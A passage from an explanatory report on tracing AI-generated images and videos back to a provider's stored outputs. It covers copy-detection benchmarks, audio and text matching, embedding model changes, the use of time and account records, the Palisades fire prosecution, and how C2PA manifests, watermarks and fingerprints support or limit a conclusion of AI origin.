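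| 23 | 0.4 | 0.6 | **0.8** | 0.6 |
| 24 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | **0.9** |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The high values form a diagonal line, which shows that the clip runs in order from second 21 to second 24. If the clip played at double speed, the line would cross the table in half as many rows. Software can find such lines by treating each pair of matching frames as a point and looking for the longest path through the points.

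Aligning the frames in time also removes false matches. A one-minute video has 60 sampled frames. If each frame had 100 false matches, there would be 6,000, mostly single frames from unrelated clips. Requiring several matches in the right order eliminates most of these. This helps less with a still shot, such as an empty sky, because its frames all look alike and can produce a run of false matches.

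*The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Pizzi, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2023) tested these methods in a public competition. The archive had about 40,000 videos. Of the 8,015 test videos, 1,840 contained copied footage and the rest were distractors. The organizers inserted parts of archive videos into other videos and then applied several edits, such as overlays, crops, speed changes, and effects that imitated screen captures or shaky recordings of a screen.

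The detection task required systems to find the right video, and the localization task required them to find the copied seconds as well. Both tasks were scored with versions of micro average precision, the measure used for DISC21.

| Task | Organizers' baseline, using SSCD | LINE CVL | Friendship First | WeChat CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60.5% | 83.6% | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| Localization | 44.1% | 70.4% | 77.1% | 91.5% |

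Changes of speed were among the easiest edits to handle because the teams matched individual frames. Crops, screenshot overlays and edits that mixed frames from several videos were the hardest. Blank frames also caused problems, because scaling every embedding to length 1 makes one black frame look like a perfect match for another. The baseline failed completely with these scaled embeddings until the organizers added score normalization.

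The best results partly reflect how the organizers built the test. Every copy in it had been edited, so two of the three teams trained a classifier to recognize edited videos and excluded the rest from the search. Pizzi and colleagues warn that this would not work in practice. *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection* (2025) reports that a system with such a filter recognized none of 100 exact copies of archive videos.

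### Matching the sound

Cropping a video or adding a caption doesn't change the soundtrack, so searching by sound can find the video's record when searching by picture fails. Many audio search systems start with a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment. They pick out the loudest points, pair those that are close together, and turn each pair into a hash of the two pitches and the time between them.

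A copy shares many of these hashes with the original, all shifted in time by the same amount. If hashes from 0.4, 1.5 and 3.2 seconds into the burning bridge clip reappear at 20.4, 21.5 and 23.2 seconds in the compilation, each is exactly 20 seconds later, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Muting the video or covering the sound with music defeats this method. Speeding up the video changes the time between the points and often the pitches. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that sound and picture may need separate systems, because some copies keep only one of them.

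There is little public evidence on how well audio search would work at this scale. Kazempourradi and colleagues had too few recordings to measure false-match rates below 1% of searches, so their strictest threshold for audio, as for video, allowed false matches at that rate.

### Changing the embedding model

A provider will eventually want a better network, but embeddings from different networks can't be compared. The seventeenth number in an embedding from one network has nothing to do with the seventeenth number in an embedding from the other, so the new network's embedding of the screenshot can't be used to search an archive built with the old network.

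The most thorough solution is to compute all the embeddings again. If one graphics processor can handle 1,000 pictures a second, ten billion pictures take about 116 days, or one day on 116 processors. A large company can afford this, but as with perceptual hashes, it requires copies of the pictures, so a provider that kept only embeddings to save space or protect privacy can't do it.

*Drift-Adapter* (2025) proposes translating the queries instead. The provider takes a sample of archived items, computes both embeddings for each, and trains a small function g that turns new embeddings b into old ones a by minimizing

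(1/n) Σⱼ |g(bⱼ) − aⱼ|².

The translated query can then search the old index. According to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), Drift-Adapter reports 95–99% of the recall that recomputing every embedding would give, while adding less than 10 microseconds per query. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) trains an adapter for the new model to keep its embeddings comparable with the old ones, and tests it on image, video and other searches.

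However, translation can't repair the old embeddings. If the old network gave two different burning bridges almost the same embedding, no change to the query will separate them. *When the Bill Falls* therefore treats reusing the old index as a way to postpone recomputing the embeddings, which a complete move to the new model still requires.

A provider without copies could also keep two indexes, one for pictures made before the change and one for those made after. It would have to compute two embeddings for every query and set a match threshold for each index, because a similarity of 0.8 can mean different things in the two networks.

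### An early test on text

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna and colleagues (2023) tested the idea of searching a provider's own outputs, using text instead of images or video. They had language models write answers to questions and stored the answers in a database. They then rewrote the answers with a paraphrasing model and used the rewritten versions to search the database for the originals.

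Every detector was set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts. With 3,000 stored answers from GPT-3.5, the search detected 96.2% of the most heavily paraphrased versions, while the best other detector tested caught 38.1%. For a smaller model, GPT2-XL, the search detected 97.8% and a watermark 55.8%.

BM25, the method that scored so well, compares the words that two texts share. Comparing embeddings of the texts' meanings worked less well, especially when the database also contained other models' answers to the same questions. With GPT2-XL, it detected 75.4% of the paraphrases, compared with 95.2% for BM25. Answers to the same question often have similar meanings, so their embeddings can be close together, like CLIP's embeddings of many pictures of burning bridges.

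Krishna and colleagues also increased the database from 1 million to 15 million texts. The detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages in the style of old books, but from 90.0% to 80.4% for passages like those in Wikipedia. For queries of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words), the rate was below 25%. They estimated that ChatGPT's outputs would fill 5 terabytes a month, and that an exhaustive search at that scale would take 130 seconds on a laptop.

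The experiment counted a search as successful if any stored text was similar enough, even if it was the wrong one. The results therefore show how well the provider could recognize its system's writing, but tracing also depends on how often it would find the right record, which the experiment didn't measure. A false-positive rate of 1% per query is also high, since a provider that checked a million human-written texts would wrongly flag 10,000.

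### OpenAI's internal search and public checker

OpenAI has said several times that it can search for its own outputs. Its *Sora System Card* (2024) lists an internal reverse video search that helps investigators assess "with high confidence" whether its Sora generator made a video. The company also planned research into "reverse embedding search tools". In September 2025, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) said that internal image and audio searches could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", and that these searches built on successful systems from ChatGPT image generation and the first version of Sora. OpenAI repeated the claim in March 2026.

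The company gives no error rates in these statements, and doesn't say how large the archive was or which edits it tested. High accuracy could mean finding nearly every unedited download, or finding most heavily cropped copies, which is much harder. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published the same day as the launch statement, is more cautious and mentions only tools that "help assess" whether the company's products created a video or a sound. Tracing a video "back to Sora" identifies only the system. A search of stored outputs would normally lead to a particular record, but OpenAI doesn't say whether its investigators use that record to find the account that generated the video.

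Other providers may run similar searches. An archive search, unlike a watermark, leaves nothing in the file for outsiders to test for, so the public usually learns of one only if the provider announces it.

The launch statement also said that all Sora videos carried C2PA metadata, a claim that outsiders could test. One user checked downloads with the official C2PA tools and found no manifest in videos with the visible Sora watermark. Only videos downloaded without the watermark, an option for subscribers to the $200-a-month plan, had one. This was a small test of one way of downloading, but it suggests that most users' videos lacked the metadata OpenAI had promised. An internal search might be the only way left to trace such a video if someone cropped out its watermark.

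OpenAI closed the Sora app on April 26, 2026, and scheduled developers' access to end on September 24. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the company will permanently delete the data associated with Sora use after any final export period. If this includes the stored videos and their fingerprints, the search will no longer be able to trace Sora videos still online.

The public checker that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 looks for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks in the uploaded file. It doesn't search the archive, so it can return "not detected" for a picture that an internal search would find. OpenAI says that it processes uploads only to run this check. The checker began with images and added audio in July. OpenAI now also lists PDFs, but not video, so the checker can't be used on an old Sora clip.

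## Descriptions, time, account and device

A pixel search for the burning bridge screenshot can return nothing if someone has changed the picture too much, or ten similar pictures if many users asked for the same scene. When the pixels no longer match, an investigator can search the descriptions in the generation records for candidates. The time, account and device in those records can help the investigator choose between candidates.

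### Prompts, captions and structured fields

A prompt is the request the user typed. A caption is a description that a model generates from the finished picture. Structured fields hold values from fixed lists, such as the model version, the type of operation (for example, creating a picture from text or editing an uploaded one) and the source type (camera, AI-generated or a mixture of the two). For the burning bridge, these fields might read as follows.

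| Description | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "our old bridge on fire, make it look like a news photo" |
| Caption | "A steel truss bridge burns at night above a river. Three people watch from the left bank." |
| Structured fields | Version 4.1; created from text; AI-generated |

The prompt records what the user wanted, but the generator may have drawn something else or added a lot. This prompt doesn't mention a river, the night or any onlookers, so a search for those words would miss it. A follow-up request such as "Same again but darker" is useless as a search key unless the provider also keeps the earlier messages. The C2PA standard allows a manifest to include the prompt as an "input" ingredient, meaning information that helped to create the file.

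A caption describes what is visible, in the same language and style for every picture, whatever the user typed. The provider can also run the captioning model on the copy found online and compare the two captions. However, the model may miscount the people in a picture or leave out the detail an investigator remembers. As with embeddings, the provider can add captions to old pictures only if it still has copies of them.

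Structured fields are exact and quick to filter, but a billion records might share the values in the table, so the fields work best for removing candidates. For example, if the provider released version 4.1 in June, that version did not make a picture that was already online in March. Because matching is exact, a wrong value in a field removes the right record completely, whereas a slightly wrong caption may only move it down the list.

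### Searching with words

Suppose someone gives the burning bridge picture to another company's model and asks for a watercolor of the same scene in snow. Copy-detection embeddings do poorly on repainted pictures like this, but most of the words that described the original still apply. A text search could go like this:

1. **Write the query.** The investigator keeps the details that repainting probably left alone, such as the steel bridge, the fire and the onlookers, and leaves out the season and the style.
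2. **Search the stored text.** A keyword search of the prompts and captions with BM25 gives rare words more weight, so "truss" counts for more than "bridge". An embedding of the text can also match "blaze" with "fire".
3. **Search the pictures.** CLIP can also compute an embedding for text, so the software can compare the query directly with the stored CLIP embeddings of pictures. SSCD has no network for text, so an archive with only SSCD embeddings can't support this step.
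4. **Filter** the results by date and structured fields.
5. **Compare the remaining pictures** with the watercolor by eye.

The same search works when no copy survives and the investigator has only a witness's memory of a deleted post. A provider that expects such queries should tune its index with sample text descriptions as well as edited copies.

A description can't identify a single output, though. In an archive of ten billion pictures, 5,000 might show a bridge on fire at night. Searching for that description would rule out all but one record in two million, but all 5,000 would match it equally well. A longer description would rule out some of them, as long as the extra details survived the repainting and appear in the stored text.

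Even the exact prompt isn't enough to identify one picture. Most generators start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Some also return four pictures per request. Those four have the same prompt, account and structured fields, and nearly the same creation time, so they differ only in their pixels and any identifier they carry.

A provider that also stores the seed, the number that determines the starting noise, may be able to recreate the picture using the prompt, settings and exact model version. It could then compare the recreated picture with the copy, even if it never kept the original. It would have to keep every old model working, and small differences between processors could still change the result.

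### Narrowing a search by time

Suppose that a pixel search of the whole archive gives 100 false matches on average, as in the earlier example with ten billion pictures. The archive covers 1,000 days, and the investigator thinks that someone made the burning bridge picture in the two days before it first appeared online. If users make the same number of pictures every day, this window keeps 1 record in 500, and the expected number of false matches falls to

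100 × 1/500 = 0.2.

The chance of at least one false match is then 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. Without the window, a false match was practically certain.

The investigator can use this gain to find more copies by lowering the match threshold. With the earlier invented figures, lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the share of edited copies found from 63% to 75%, and the two-day window keeps the expected number of false matches at 0.2.

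But the original has to be inside the window. If 10% of pictures first appear online more than two days after they are made, a two-day window will miss them, and the share of copies the search finds will drop from 75% to 67.5%. So it makes sense to start with a short window and widen it if the search finds nothing.

| Window before the first posting | Share of the archive | Expected false matches |
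|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in 500 | 0.2 |
| 20 days | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| 200 days | 1 in 5 | 20 |
| 1,000 days | All | 100 |

These figures assume that lookalikes are spread evenly over time, which is least likely for pictures of news events. If a real bridge burned that week, thousands of users may have asked for pictures of burning bridges in the same two days. If half of the archive's lookalikes fall inside the window, the expected number of false matches drops only from 100 to 50. A date window therefore helps more with a picture of an unusual subject than with one of many pictures of the same event.

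### Ruling out a record by time

If a copy was online at 9:00 and the provider generated the matching picture at 11:00, the copy did not come from that output, however similar the two are. The output may have come from the copy instead, for example if someone used an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine news photograph. The pixels match equally well in either direction, but the times show which picture came first.

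One reliable copy from before the recorded output time is enough to exclude a record. Later copies are much weaker evidence, and no number of them can confirm the record. A picture posted at noon could have come from an output generated at 11:00, but it could also be an older picture whose earlier copies the investigator hasn't found.

An investigator who misreads timestamps can exclude the right record. Suppose a post appeared at 8 p.m. on December 4 in Los Angeles, and the provider's record, stored in UTC, has a time of 2 a.m. on December 5. The post appeared at 4 a.m. UTC on December 5, two hours after the generation, but an investigator who doesn't convert the times would think the generation came six hours after the post. The investigator should also use the posting time from the platform's server, because the date inside a file may come from a phone with the wrong time. If a platform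 lets users replace the picture in an old post, the date it shows may be from before the picture existed.

A manifest can contain a trusted time-stamp, which the signer obtains from an outside authority. According to C2PA, the time-stamp establishes that this exact file and its manifest existed at a given time. The file may be older, and a signer who was offline can add the time-stamp later if the signing certificate has not expired. A picture time-stamped on Thursday could therefore have already existed on Monday. To rule it out as the source of a Monday post, an investigator needs proof that it did not exist when the post appeared, and usually has to trust the provider's own log of when it generated the picture.

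### Who could have changed a field

How far to trust a time or any other detail depends on who could have altered it without leaving a trace.

| Location of the field | Who could change it unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary metadata in the file | Anyone who has the file |
| Signed manifest | Someone who controls the signing key |
| The provider's archive | Staff or intruders who can edit its records |

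Ordinary metadata includes the Exif fields that cameras write and the IPTC fields that news organizations use, none of which are signed. Some generators that people run at home also write the prompt and settings into an unsigned text field. Anyone could replace that prompt with a more incriminating one, or copy the whole field into a real photograph to make it look AI-generated. If an unsigned field contains an identifier or a date, the provider can still use it to look for a matching record in its archive, and then rely on that record rather than the field.

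A manifest's signature protects its statements only from later changes. C2PA says that a valid manifest is not a judgment about whether its contents are true. The provider's server knows which model it ran, so a signed model version from that server is good evidence. But if a user types "photographed in Lancaster" into an editing program and the program signs the file, the signature protects a statement that nobody checked.

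Where the signing happens also matters. Young and colleagues don't think a conventional offline device can give high-confidence results, and they recommend secure hardware inside the device. The same concern applies to a generator on a home computer, because the computer's owner may be able to tamper with the software before it signs anything.

The file often won't identify the account used to generate it. According to IPTC's summary, a European code of practice encourages providers to leave privacy-sensitive details out of the metadata, or to put them in a separate field if they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them. An investigator who wants to identify the account therefore usually needs the provider's archive.

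### From output to account to person

Even a perfect match leads only to a record, and any account in it may belong to a reseller. Many apps have no image model of their own and send their users' requests to a provider through an API, a connection between two programs. The provider may then see one business account for millions of pictures. The investigator then needs the app's own records, which may identify the user or another reseller, or may no longer exist.

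An account that belongs to an individual is evidence of who made the request, but not proof. Families and offices share accounts, and thieves use stolen ones. Someone can also open an account with a false name and a disposable email address.

Device details can help distinguish between these possibilities. Theft is less likely if the request came from the laptop the account's owner uses every day, at an hour when they were sending other messages, than if it came from a new device in another country, though the owner could be traveling. An internet address is weaker evidence than a device identifier, because it can be shared by a household or, on some mobile networks, by many unrelated customers. Even a reliable device identifier can't show who was using the device.

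The person who made a picture may not be the one who posted it. The maker of the burning bridge could have sent it to a friend as a joke, with no idea that the friend would present it as news. Suppose an investigator is 99% sure of the match, 90% sure that the account's owner made the request, and 80% sure that the owner also posted the picture. If each figure already takes the previous steps as true, the chance that all three are true is

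0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 71%.

Account details can also help an investigator choose between matches. A two-day window would reduce the 5,000 records of burning bridges to about 10, if users made such images at an even rate. If one of the 10 records has the same email address as the profile that first posted the picture, it is probably the right one, because the two would rarely share an address by chance. But an investigator who uses the address to choose the record should not also count it as separate proof that the profile's owner made the picture.

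When somebody generates a picture on their own device, the provider may have no record, or only a record of a request, as Microsoft might for pictures made in Paint. The remaining evidence is on the device, in saved files or the program's history. An investigator has to know whose device to examine before using this evidence, so it can support an existing suspicion about a person but rarely prompts a new one.

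### The Palisades fire prosecution

An AI-generated image became part of a criminal case after the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people in Los Angeles in January 2025. Federal prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, of lighting a small brush fire just after midnight on January 1. Firefighters thought they had put it out, but it smoldered underground and flared up again on January 7.

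A federal agent set out the evidence in an affidavit attached to the *Criminal Complaint* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. According to the agent, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT on July 11, 2024 for a "dystopian painting" of a burning forest, a crowd running from the flames, and poor people outside a gate while the rich laughed and danced behind it. The agent included the image ChatGPT produced, listing it last among nine examples of additional evidence that Rinderknecht had started the fire maliciously.

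Investigators identified Rinderknecht from phone location data and security cameras and then obtained more than 40 search warrants, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind*. Firehouse's *Feds Tell Jurors Revenge Reason for Deadly Palisades Fire* (2026) reported that prosecutors said an AI-generated image of a burning city was on his phone. The investigation thus went from a suspect to his pictures, the opposite of tracing, and nobody had to match an edited copy.

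Starting from a known person also made it easier to connect the prompts to him. The affidavit quotes a ChatGPT prompt from November 2024 and a message to a family member from August 2024, both about burning a Bible. The agent cited them as evidence of malice, but they also suggest that the same person wrote both. On the night of the fire, a screen recording on his iPhone captured his calls to 911 and a question to ChatGPT about fires caused by cigarettes. The recording ties that question to a particular device and time, which an account name alone could not do.

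The July prompt was evidence that Rinderknecht had asked for a certain scene 174 days before the fire, but not that he was on the hillside. Phone data from his attempts to call 911 placed the phone within about 30 to 40 feet of where the fire began, around the time it became visible. He also told investigators that he had walked up the hill, so they did not have to infer his presence from the phone alone. Data from T-Mobile and AT&T showed no other phone nearby, but this did not rule out another person, because Verizon's data was no longer available and, as the defense noted, a hiker might not carry a phone.

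The Associated Press (2026) reported that Judge Anne Hwang barred prosecutors from showing the AI-generated images before the first trial began. According to the same report, the defense called the images "very, very prejudicial" and said prosecutors had taken them out of context. *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect’s vision of burning city* (2026), a News Times reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported that Hwang did let jurors see the prompts. ChatGPT had at first refused some of them. A provider that stores refused requests will therefore have descriptions of pictures it never made, and a text search could return them alongside real outputs.

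Luciano-Adams reports that Hwang told the jury to treat the ChatGPT records only as evidence of possible motive, state of mind or intent, not of the arson itself. Even for that purpose they need care, because the lead agent had gone through more than 8,000 interactions, and a collection that large may well contain something that looks significant after a disaster. He described dozens of related images, so the theme recurred, but it was inequality and environmental destruction rather than a plan to start a fire. Miami Herald's *In Palisades fire trial, judge bars evidence of alleged burned Bible* reports that he also agreed under questioning that he had found no searches about arson on the devices. Judging how strongly such a prompt points to arson would require knowing how many people ask for burning landscapes and never light a fire.

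The first jury deadlocked 10–2 in favor of acquittal. Prosecutors then obtained a new indictment with two charges instead of three, and a second jury convicted Rinderknecht of both on November 20, 2026, as Paoletto reported in *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire* (2026). He faces between 5 and 40 years in prison, and the court has scheduled sentencing for March 17.

The conviction does not show that the image record persuaded anyone. At the retrial, the prosecutor pointed to witnesses, surveillance video, phone data and analysis of the fire, according to *Jury Deliberations Underway in Second Palisades Arson Trial* (2026). Jurors cited Rinderknecht's testimony as key evidence, according to Eastman's Legal Insurrection blog post *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (2026).

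## When an edited image still counts as the same output

A search of the archive ends with two pictures, the copy found online and an output on record. Someone then has to decide whether they are the same, which can mean three things:

- **Same file:** every byte agrees. An exact hash can settle this.
- **Same picture:** a viewer who saw both would call them one picture. Perceptual hashes and embeddings try to measure this.
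- **Derived from:** someone made the copy from the output, directly or through other copies. Tracing depends on this relation.

Derivation runs in one direction, so the burning bridge screenshot derives from the generator's output but not the reverse. A similarity score does not show that direction, because it is the same whichever picture came first. The score can also be high when both pictures derive from a third and neither derives from the other.

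After a long series of edits, an image can still derive from the original without counting as the same output. Someone could turn the burning bridge into a lighthouse in 200 steps, each too small to notice, but nobody would call the first and last images the same picture.

### Five hard cases

In each of these cases, the found picture and the archived output are different files.

| Found picture | Output in the archive | Same picture? | Derived from the output? |
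|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped copy | The full picture | Usually | Yes |
| Real person in front of a generated background | The background | In part | In part |
| Scene repainted by another model | The original scene | Debatable | Yes |
| One output of a prompt | Another output of the same prompt | Possibly | No |
| Real photograph | The photograph after slight retouching with an AI tool | Yes | No |

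**The cropped copy** clearly derives from the output, but whether it is the same picture depends on what the crop removes. Cutting away some of the sky above the burning bridge changes little, while a crop that leaves only one onlooker's face makes a different picture. This judgment is unnecessary if a manifest records the original as the parent and the crop as an edit, as in C2PA's example of a newspaper photograph.

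**A generated background** gives a picture two sources. Suppose someone photographs a friend and puts the generated picture of the burning bridge behind her. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) would treat the photograph as the parent and the background as a component that an editing program "placed" in it. A search of the provider's archive could find the right record for the background, which fills most of the image, but that record can't be used to tell whether the friend is real.

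**The repainted scene** may not share a single pixel with the output it derives from, though a specially trained search can often find that output. The C2PA standard can record the derivation under either of two categories, without specifying whether the winter version is still the same picture. A program that treats it as an edit would list the original as the parent, while one that treats it as a new picture would list the original as an input, like a prompt.

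**Two outputs of one prompt** can look alike even though neither is derived from the other. A match between one user's picture and another user's record is therefore a false match. It still correctly identifies the system that made the picture, but it leads to the wrong account.

With a **retouched photograph**, the AI output derives from the found picture, rather than the other way around as is usual. This case causes the most trouble for anyone who treats an archive match as proof of AI origin.

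### From an archive match to "AI-generated"

The reasoning behind that conclusion has five premises:

1. The found picture matches an output in the provider's archive.
2. If the two match, they are the same picture.
3. If they are the same picture, the found one derives from the output.
4. The provider's AI system produced the output.
5. If an AI system produced a picture, AI generated what the picture shows.

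Together the premises imply that AI generated what the found picture shows. The software establishes the first premise, and the provider's logs support the fourth. The second fails for some lookalikes, but a stricter match threshold or careful visual comparison can catch most of those errors. Better matching cannot fix the problems with premises 3 and 5.

Suppose a photographer posts a real picture of a bridge on fire. A stranger downloads it and asks an AI tool to brighten the sky, and the tool's provider stores the result in its archive. The photographer's original file now matches that record. Premise 3 is false, because the output came from the photograph. The conclusion is also false, because no AI system created or edited the photographer's file. A more accurate fingerprint would still match the two pictures, because they are nearly identical.

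If an investigator finds the stranger's brighter version instead, premise 3 holds because the picture came out of an AI system, but premise 5 fails because the fire is real.

The second problem has arisen with news photographs. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes a picture of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The picture carried Google's SynthID watermark, and the pilot appeared to have only four fingers on each hand. Yet the scene was apparently genuine. A video of it had circulated on March 2, satellite images confirmed the location, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found an earlier version on Telegram that was blurry but otherwise identical. Someone had probably used AI to sharpen it. The fact-checkers started from a watermark rather than an archive match, but concluding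 from either one alone that an image is AI-generated relies on premise 5.

Retouching can also change what a picture appears to prove. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick report that a picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq showed signs of Google's AI. The original showed the same scene with a much smaller fire and smoke column. Calling the altered picture real would be about as misleading as calling it AI-generated.

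Losing the distinction between retouching and generation can harm the people in the pictures. In April 2026, President Trump shared a collage of eight Iranian women who he said were facing execution. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) reports that the pictures were real photographs that had been visibly altered, probably with AI. Iran's embassy in South Africa then mocked the post with eight fully generated portraits. If both sets had come from one provider's tools, a search of its archive would have matched all sixteen faces. Alimardani argues that the distinction matters because it determines whether a photograph has any connection to a verifiable life.

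John Collomosse, who leads Adobe's research on content authenticity, told Cooper in *Beyond deepfakes* that the label "AI" means less and less because even basic operations such as upscaling now use AI. An archive match alone supports a weaker conclusion than the label does, namely that the provider's system has probably handled this picture or a closely related one.

### Recording the edited region

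A provider can repair premise 5 by storing the uploaded picture and the region its tool changed. A C2PA manifest can use "regions of interest" to mark which parts of an image, document, recording or video AI modified. An investigator with such a record could report that AI brightened the sky but did not change the burning bridge.

The same record can help with premise 3, because the upload and the output differ only inside the edited region. An investigator could proceed as follows:

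1. Line up the found picture with the stored output by matching small details, such as the joints of the girders.
2. Compare them outside the edited region. Agreement there shows a common origin but can't separate the photograph from its retouched version.
3. Compare them inside the region. If the found picture has the brighter sky, it derives from the output. If it has the original sky, it comes from the photograph, and the AI tool played no part in it.

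The third step works only if the difference between the two versions is large enough to survive compression. If someone changed only a few pixels, a re-encoded copy might match both versions equally well. When an AI tool sharpens a whole photograph, as may have happened with the pilot, the edited region is the entire frame, so the stored upload is the only part of the record that shows how much of the scene is real.

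The provider should work out the changed region by comparing the upload with the output, because the area the user selected may be too small. *Who Shaped What?* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental editor in which users paint over the part they want to change. The editor sends the whole picture to the image model and instructs it to preserve the rest. If the model follows this instruction imperfectly, it will change pixels the user didn't select.

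Checking software also has to read the first action in a C2PA manifest to tell an existing picture enhanced by AI from a purely generated one. In C2PA's examples, the enhancement edit and the generated picture have the same source-type value, so a checker that looks only at that value would give both pictures the same label. The first action is "opened" for the existing picture and "created" for the generated one.

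Even accurately locating the edited region doesn't establish whether the edit matters. After federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, an AI-enhanced frame from a genuine video of the shooting went viral. Pretti was holding a phone, but Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick report that some people saw a weapon in the enhanced version. Changing one hand can alter a picture's meaning more than replacing the sky, so a person still has to look at the edit.

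The record also can't establish how much of the work belongs to the user. Sahni and colleagues asked 20 people to edit images and then showed them a history of their actions in each region of the image. The participants credited themselves with directing the changes and the AI with the visual details, sometimes within a single region. Fourteen rated their own contribution lower when the AI had suggested what to edit. Seeing the history helped participants remember what they had done but didn't always change whom they credited.

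### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues examined what a checker can conclude from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed favorable conditions, in which the provider generates and signs each file on its own secure servers, uses all three methods, and links their databases.

The manifest check has three possible outcomes. The file has a manifest whose hash matches, has one whose hash doesn't match, or has none. The watermark check has five:

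- The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.
- It leads to a stored manifest whose hash doesn't match.
- The checker can read the watermark, but the manifest is missing from the database.
- The checker finds no watermark.
- An error prevents the check.

The fingerprint check has the same five outcomes, with a matching fingerprint in place of a readable watermark. That gives 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 combinations, of which the study lists 60 as possible. The other 15 include a watermark that leads to an exact match while the fingerprint matches nothing. The table below groups the 60 by their final result.

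| Result | Meaning | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media validates | Exact copy with its valid manifest attached | 16 | High |
| Match | Exact copy, identified through its watermark | 4 | High |
| Possible match | A person needs to review it | 8 | Low or lowest |
| Media modified | The checker can't verify who produced this version | 10 | Low or lowest |
| Indeterminate | The checker can't determine the origin | 22 | Low, lowest or none |

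High confidence means that the file is the one the provider signed and that nobody has changed the provider's statements about it. Of the 20 combinations that reach this level, 16 have a valid attached manifest whose hash matches the file. In the other 4, the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. Two of those 4 have a different manifest attached to the file, perhaps because someone replaced the original, but the watermark still leads to the right one.

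The combinations are not equally likely, so the share of files that get a high-confidence result need not be a third. Young and colleagues expect most files to get no useful result until manifests become more common.

An edited copy can't complete either route, because both end in an exact hash match. For the burning bridge screenshot, the watermark might lead to the right record and the fingerprint might match, but the hash would not. The study rates this combination as "media modified" with low confidence, because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. If only the fingerprint matched, confidence would drop to the lowest level. An editing program could sign the edited copy with a new manifest, but the high-confidence result would then apply to the edited file.

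If a long identifier reads back without errors and the stored picture has the same flames, girders and onlookers, an investigator has little reason to doubt that the screenshot derives from that picture, despite the low rating. The study's high confidence is about whether the file is the same, while tracing is about whether one image derives from another. However, the investigator can't assume that the provider's signed statements still describe everything in the edited copy.

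One of the study's ratings seems too cautious. When a fingerprint search finds a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly, the study calls the result only a "possible match" and asks for human review, citing the granularity of the fingerprints. But granularity affects only how reliably the search finds the right record. If the hash matches, the file is an exact copy, however the manifest was found. Review makes sense if the checks conflict, for example if an exact copy seems to lack its watermark, but the study gives the same rating when the watermark check was merely unavailable.

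Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, because people may trust weaker ones too much. They would leave the rest, including fingerprint matches, to investigators, who can check each one by hand. The fingerprint also protects against copied watermarks. If a file has no manifest and its watermark leads to a record with a different fingerprint, the result changes from "media modified" to "indeterminate".

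This caution makes it harder to defend a retouched photograph. The study proposes showing viewers the edited region and a thumbnail of the original, so they can see how little AI changed. But someone trying to discredit the photograph could post a screenshot of the retouched version, leaving the manifest available only through a low-confidence route. A public tool that followed the recommendation would then show nothing, while a simpler tool that only detects watermarks would still report AI.

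### What a fingerprint can prove

Collomosse and Parsons (2024) report in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* that Adobe computes fingerprints for many millions of images a day from its Firefly generator so that it can recover lost manifests.

They have an answer to the concern that a small edit could change a picture's meaning but not its fingerprint. They train their network to ignore non-editorial changes, such as resizing and compression, and to react to editorial ones, which alter the content. The training uses a contrastive loss L, much like SSCD's, in two terms:

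total loss = L(non-editorial changes) − L(editorial changes).

The minus sign reverses the usual goal for editorial changes, so the network learns to move an altered picture away from its original. Collomosse and Parsons want this so that the altered picture doesn't receive the original's record.

In tracing, however, a fingerprint that reacts strongly to an alteration makes the original harder to find, and investigators often want the original because someone has altered it to mislead people. A provider could use one embedding to search for possible sources and a more sensitive fingerprint to decide whether the original's manifest still describes the copy.

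The developers must also choose in advance which changes count as editorial. Sharpening would be harmless in most holiday photographs, but it made some people see a weapon in Pretti's hand.

After the search, Adobe runs a matcher on the candidates. Collomosse and Parsons found this step essential for excluding false matches at scale. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a different second check, which examines whether small details in two pictures line up geometrically. It did not improve detection when they held false matches to the same rate. Adobe's finding may still hold, because a trained network like Adobe's may notice differences that a geometric check misses. But Kazempourradi and colleagues note that Adobe has not released the code for its image comparator, which makes its performance hard for outsiders to test.

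Supporters of fingerprints acknowledge their limits. Collomosse and Parsons call fingerprint search inexact and consider it impractical on its own. A browser would have to send a query for every picture without a manifest, which would be slow and bad for privacy. The browser also couldn't tell whether a picture had lost its manifest or never had one. The Content Authenticity Initiative also says fingerprint matches can't be perfectly certain.

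The disagreement with Microsoft's study is clearest for the burning bridge screenshot. The browser extension described by Collomosse and Parsons displays the manifest next to the picture if the watermark leads to one and the fingerprints match. Young and colleagues would give the same evidence a low rating and prefer not to show it to the public.

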